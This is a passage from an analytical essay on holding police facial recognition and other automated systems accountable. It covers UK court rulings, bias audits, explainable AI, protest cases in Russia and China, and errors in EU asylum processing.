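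The case grew out of a false positive, but Thompson and Carlo's legal argument concerned officers' discretion, not error. They argued that the Met's policy of September 2024 left officers too free to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras, the argument that had succeeded under ground 1 in *Bridges*. They did not claim that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court refused to admit expert reports on how widely the cameras could reach and how well they worked, because neither question was relevant to whether the policy was lawful.

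The judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The policy allowed the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security such as at major events, or where intelligence suggested that a wanted person would be present. It also had detailed rules about who could go on a watchlist. The judges held that these restrictions cured the defects identified in Bridges. They described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) argues that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

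The claimants hardly made an argument about error, so this ruling doesn't test whether a court would accept one. But it suggests that other arguments can also lose force when the police respond to them. Bridges won largely because the rules were too loose, and six years later the Met won because it had written tighter ones. The Met could answer an objection about discretion by revising a policy, much as it could answer one about false alerts by adjusting a threshold.

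### Searching stored photographs

The low false alert rate applies only to live cameras. In a *retrospective* search, police compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with photographs they already hold. In December 2025 Liberty Investigates, a British investigative journalism unit, reported on racial bias in police facial recognition. Drawing on its work, Ojo writes that police had used an algorithm with a known demographic bias for years and lobbied to keep using it. This supports Aradau and Blanke more strongly than anything in the Met's figures, because the police knew about the errors and still wanted to keep the software.

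Police inspectors found similar problems in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage of their report, the retrospective algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead requiring further enquiries, and some did too little checking before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users searched with blurred pictures or ones containing several faces. The High Court had assumed in 2019 that an officer would form an independent opinion of each match. The inspectors examined a different use of the technology, but their findings support the Court of Appeal's doubts about that assumption.

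Parliament has not passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. The government consulted on a legal framework until February 2026. That month Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, called for an immediate pause in the Met's expansion of facial recognition. Her report cited the lack of clear legal authority and the disproportionate effect on black and brown communities, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). According to Big Brother Watch (2026), the Met announced another trial in November, in which 100 officers carry handheld devices that can scan a person's face on the street.

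## What follows for holding automated systems to account

British police forces could answer many of the complaints about facial recognition by improving the software or the rules for using it. In their book, Aradau and Blanke examine three forms of accountability that people can demand beyond such improvements. *Accountability through error* means testing a system and publishing its mistakes. *Accountability through explanation* means that the system's makers give reasons for its results. Aradau and Blanke favour the third form, *accountability through refusal*, in which people reject the system's use by anything from a private "no" to a lawsuit or a ban.

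### Audits and upgrades

An audit compares a system's results with the right answers. Aradau and Blanke object that this treats mistakes as the problem and a version with fewer mistakes as the solution, so critics have partly agreed in advance to accept that version. Aradau and Blanke write that accountability through error presents a system as "fallible but ultimately correctable and therefore always desirable".

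A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, applied this reasoning to facial recognition. It found that the results too often showed clear racial and gender bias, but called for a temporary suspension rather than a permanent ban because it considered the technology not yet mature enough. In China, a system for catching jaywalkers displayed the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu on a public screen after matching her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. The police admitted the mistake and said that an upgrade had fixed it, but this left open whether they should display jaywalkers' faces at all.

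Safiya Noble, a scholar of information studies, found that Google's results for searches about Black girls were full of pornography. She blamed the company's need for advertising, along with racism and sexism in society. After she published an early article about this, Google changed its algorithm and hid some of the results. Aradau and Blanke argue that Google corrected an error and left her wider criticism unanswered. That seems right, though the correction still helped people who would otherwise have seen those results.

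Aradau and Blanke contrast this with Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team. In their account, the company forced her out after she co-wrote a paper questioning its reliance on ever larger collections of text. Google said she had resigned. They conclude that a company will correct errors as long as doing so doesn't interfere with what it is optimising for.

Gebru had earlier worked with Joy Buolamwini on *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. The software was wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's gender is different from identifying them, so these figures don't measure how often police software matches a woman to the wrong name. The audit did put pressure on the companies, and Microsoft reported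 an improvement for darker-skinned people after the controversy. Its researchers acknowledged that a harder problem remained: what to do when a system reflects a society's biases and not just gaps in its data.

TU Delft's *The political dimension of algorithmic error* reaches a similar view through Théo Lepage-Richer's history of machine learning, which describes how researchers came to treat errors as temporary setbacks rather than limits on the knowledge an algorithm can produce. On that view, a critic who reports an error also helps train the next version.

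### Explanations and trust

Even the designers of a neural network can find it hard to understand how it works. *Explainable AI* methods give people reasons for a system's results. Some use a separate program to analyse the outputs, so a company can offer explanations while keeping its model secret. For facial recognition, the explanation is often a picture of the face that highlights the regions that most affected the match.

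Aradau and Blanke argue that a picture highlighting the facial features behind a match builds trust without showing that the match is right. Suppose a camera outside a railway station flags a teacher as a wanted burglar, and the picture highlights the eyes and jaw. The picture may describe the calculation accurately, because the teacher's eyes and jaw are like the burglar's, but it also gives the officer another reason to believe a false alert. Aradau and Blanke cite research in which such visualisations led algorithm designers to trust the results too much. They also report that explainable facial recognition still fell well short of what American courts require from human examiners, who write detailed reports based on scars and other specific marks.

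Aradau and Blanke are less persuasive when they treat explainable AI in general as a way to reassure the public. DARPA, which funded a large research programme on it, said it wanted users to "appropriately trust" their systems, which ought to include distrusting them when they are wrong. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom they cite with approval, wants developers to build models that people can understand directly, even if that takes more work. European data protection law also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The law is vague about what that information must include, but someone who wants to challenge a decision will usually need to know how it was made.

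### A wildlife park in Hangzhou and the cameras in Moscow

Aradau and Blanke take their main examples of refusal from China and Russia, partly to counter the idea that people there simply put up with surveillance. Guo Bing, a law professor, had an annual pass to a wildlife park in Hangzhou that checked visitors' fingerprints. When the park switched to facial recognition, he sued it under consumer protection law. The courts ordered the park to delete his facial data and repay him, but he kept appealing because he wanted a ruling on whether a zoo could demand such data at all. He objected to the demand itself, not to being misidentified, so more accurate software would not have answered his complaint.

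But Guo's objection may have been fairly narrow. The Economist Intelligence Unit reported that he was happy for the government to scan his face in the public interest. Aradau and Blanke cite this as an example of Western reports playing down the Chinese cases. If the report is accurate, though, he objected to a zoo's use of facial recognition, not the state's, so his case is weaker evidence about police surveillance.

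By early 2020 Moscow had more than 105,000 cameras with facial recognition, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Facial Recognition Over Privacy Claims* (2020). The Russian activist Alyona Popova and the opposition politician Vladimir Milov asked a court to ban the technology's use at protests and mass events, but in March the court ruled that the system did not violate citizens' privacy. A similar suit by Popova had already failed, as Biometric Update's *Moscow court dismisses lawsuit to ban facial biometrics surveillance in the city* reports. Aradau and Blanke appear to merge the two suits. They describe the city's technology department arguing that Popova could not prove that facial recognition had identified her when she was arrested at a demonstration against sexual violence. To answer that argument, she would have needed a record of how the police had used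 the system, which an audit of its error rate would not have provided.

Popova and Milov then complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the use of facial recognition at a rally in September 2019, according to Human Rights Watch's *Moscow's Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged* (2020). Another Moscow protester, Nikolay Glukhin, had applied to the same court some months earlier, in January 2020. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court held that Russia had violated his rights by using facial recognition to identify, locate and arrest him. The judges found no "pressing social need" for this, and said that such use could discourage others from protesting peacefully.

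Glukhin's case supports Aradau and Blanke because the harm came from the police correctly identifying him. A more accurate system could harm more protesters in the same way. But the judges did not reject facial recognition altogether. They called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live use. A government could therefore answer part of the ruling by writing better rules, as the Met did in London.

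The ruling also came too late to offer Russian protesters much protection. Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022. A week later, according to an official document reproduced by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, Moscow police took someone to a station because a system called Sphera had identified them as a rally participant. The European Court of Human Rights still decides cases against Russia, and found at least one violation in 153 of its 156 judgments on the country in 2025.

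### The case against better recognition

The Brazilian computer scientist Nina da Hora makes a more sweeping argument for refusal in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), which calls facial recognition "computational epistemicide". *Epistemicide* literally means the killing of knowledge. The philosopher Sueli Carneiro uses it for the denial of Black people's authority as knowers, and da Hora applies it to software that takes away people's say in how others identify them.

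Da Hora follows a face through a typical system. A surveillance image contains about two million pixel values. The software finds a face, marks five points on it, and uses them to turn and crop it into a standard picture of 12,544 pixels. A neural network reduces that picture to 512 numbers, which the software compares with another set of 512 to produce a similarity score. The system thus replaces the question of whether two pictures show the same person with the question of whether two sets of numbers are close enough. People who know each other allow for illness, age and mood, while the software treats much of this variation as noise. Da Hora therefore sees the threshold for a match as a policy about which errors are acceptable, and for whom.

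She says that research on bias is necessary and builds on it, but she doesn't think equal error rates would remove the harm, because the system would still give institutions the power to decide who someone is from a set of numbers. She also warns that better accuracy can make a system look legitimate and help it spread, much as the Met cited its low false alert rate when it expanded its system.

Some of da Hora's strongest evidence nevertheless consists of errors. She reports that false matches have led to at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States, all of Black people. One of them was Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held for thirty hours. When he said he was not the man in the surveillance image, an officer replied that the computer said he was. She also reports that 90.5% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil between March and October 2019 were Black.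 That figure alone doesn't show how much of the racial imbalance came from the software, and the same is true of the imbalance in the Met's false alerts.

Supporters of facial recognition say it might help to find missing children and violent criminals. Da Hora replies that they are using exceptional cases to justify permanent surveillance of everyone, and that the people who build the system are not the ones most exposed to it. This is a good reason to ask who makes the decision, but we still need a way to weigh a child's rescue against the scanning of a million strangers. The people being scanned might not all refuse the technology, given the favourable poll of Londoners that the Met cited, but opinion could differ from the citywide average in the neighbourhoods where police use the cameras most.

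### Errors and fakes at Europe's borders

Refusal is also harder for someone who needs an institution's help. An asylum seeker who walks out of an interview may lose the chance of protection. Aradau and Perret (2022), in *The politics of (non-)knowledge at Europe's borders*, find that European authorities describe their own failures in such cases as errors, which they can correct, but suspect migrants of producing fakes.

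In 2017 the European Asylum Support Office, the EU agency that helped national authorities to process asylum claims, introduced a form for assessing interviews. Reviewers graded each part of an interview on a scale from "correct" to "significant error". An interview counted as high quality if fewer than 20% of its parts had minor errors and none had significant ones. Error was thus a normal part of the agency's work, and staff had to record it and keep it within limits.

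In April 2018 the charity Advocates Abroad complained about the agency's interview of a man known as Mr X in Greece. Over two days, he had faced highly inappropriate questions about his sexuality. The charity said that the caseworker had been hostile and ignorant about sexual orientation, and described a wider pattern of abuse. The agency admitted "a severe error of judgment" but denied a systemic problem. It replied late, on the day Mr X was deported, and he was later feared dead. The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found maladministration, but said it was difficult to see how the mistakes in his case could still be corrected. The agency promised changes to its training and checks, which might help later applicants.

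Mohammed Bilali lost his protection when Austrian officials corrected a mistake they had made. He said he was stateless and came from a refugee camp in Algeria. The officials assumed he was Algerian and gave him protection because of conditions there. They later decided that he was Moroccan and withdrew it. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that he had not misled anyone, but held that he had never been eligible, whoever was to blame for the error.

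Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and human officials made the decisions in both. But Aradau and Perret find a similar pattern in the use of biometric technology. In 2016, Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, rejected some 54,300 sets of prints because of poor quality. Officials recorded such failures while the EU continued to plan a larger database with facial images. Aradau and Perret also cite Debbie Lisle, who observed that staff in a laboratory developing security devices usually blamed failures on the device. In the Bridges case, the High Court had relied on a human check to catch the software's mistakes. Responsibility can therefore shift from people to machines, or from machines to people, without helping the person harmed.

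### Who gets to call it an error

Ananny (2022), in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*, argues that people define errors as well as find them, by deciding how much of a system to examine. One of his examples is the airline TUI, whose software treated passengers with the title "Miss" as children. It assigned each of them a weight of about 77 pounds instead of 152, so ten women could make the estimated load 750 pounds too low. British investigators attributed the error to cultural differences in the meaning of "Miss". They could also have described it as a programmer's false assumption or a missing safety check, and under each description a different person would be responsible for fixing it.

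Some people may not see an error where others do. Ananny quotes the political geographer Louise Amoore, who argues that apparent errors are "integral to the algorithm's form of being". Her argument is close to Aradau and Blanke's view of optimisation, but it is theoretical and doesn't show that any particular error is unavoidable. *Oops?* (Mike Ananny and Simogne Hudson, 2025) introduces a collection of essays that includes Eugene Jang's study of healthcare companies that knowingly used faulty decision software for financial gain. A company may save money from what a patient experiences as a mistake. Ananny and Hudson therefore ask who has the power to diagnose a failure, repair it and assign responsibility.

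Ananny is more hopeful than Aradau and Blanke about what critics can do with errors. He thinks they can turn an error into a public problem by showing that it comes from unjust conditions that people cannot avoid. Otherwise, a company can treat it as a quirk to fix privately and in its own time. On this view, Noble's discovery was useful because she connected the search results to advertising and racism. Even if Google corrected the results without accepting her argument, other people could still adopt it.

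Aradau later moves closer to this approach. In her 2025 entry, she proposes asking "how is error?" instead of "what is error?". She means asking which errors come to light, how people rank them, who disputes them, and what happens to those affected. India's Aadhaar programme, which gives residents an identity number based on biometric data, shows why these questions matter. People whose fingerprints are damaged or hard to capture can become "errors" in the system. Because other services rely on the same number, a single failure can exclude them from several services.

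Aradau also claims that critics cannot challenge error in the name of accuracy or truth, because biometric systems are probabilistic and depend on social judgements. If she means that people can never complain about inaccuracy, this doesn't follow. No kitchen scale is perfect, but a customer can still object to one that adds half a kilogram. Someone whom Aadhaar fails to recognise may want a system that works for them, which an audit could bring. Her claim is more convincing as a warning against relying on accuracy alone, especially when people don't want a system to identify them at all.

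### Deciding how much error to accept

Audits can also help people to refuse. Bridges's lawsuit, which Aradau and Blanke class as refusal, succeeded partly by demanding a test for bias. Aradau and Blanke acknowledge some of this, citing the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's view that audits can serve people who want to abolish a system and saying that refusals can build on errors and failures. The three kinds of accountability are better understood as demands that people can combine than as rival strategies.

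Aradau and Blanke give no rule for deciding how much error is acceptable. A police force with a false positive rate as low as the Met's could reasonably ask them whether that is low enough. If they think no rate would be, they need a separate argument against the surveillance that doesn't depend on error. Otherwise, they need to explain how to determine an acceptable rate.

The best reply in their work is that no general rule could settle the matter. Aradau calls the optimisation of error "a political decision about what a specific biometric technology does in the world". Suppose three institutions use the same software and each gets 100 false alerts from 100,000 people. A false alert at a library might mean showing a membership card. At a railway station it might mean being stopped by the police, and at a benefits office it might leave a family without money. A single limit on the false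 positive rate would treat these three outcomes as equally serious. People would therefore have to argue openly about each use, including whether to allow it at all.

That argument would need evidence about who is wrongly flagged or missed, which groups they belong to, and what happens to them afterwards. Audits can provide much of this evidence, so Aradau and Blanke's position depends on audits more than their criticism suggests. They also quote questions from the Latin American activists Joana Varon and Paz Peña that can't be answered with an error rate, such as whether a system exists to watch the poor and whether its developers belong to the group it targets.

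But calling the decision political leaves open who should make it, and what protects a minority if the majority is willing to let it bear most of the errors. Asylum seekers cannot vote in the countries that judge their claims, and Aradau and Perret found that asylum seekers had no part in assessing the errors in their own cases.
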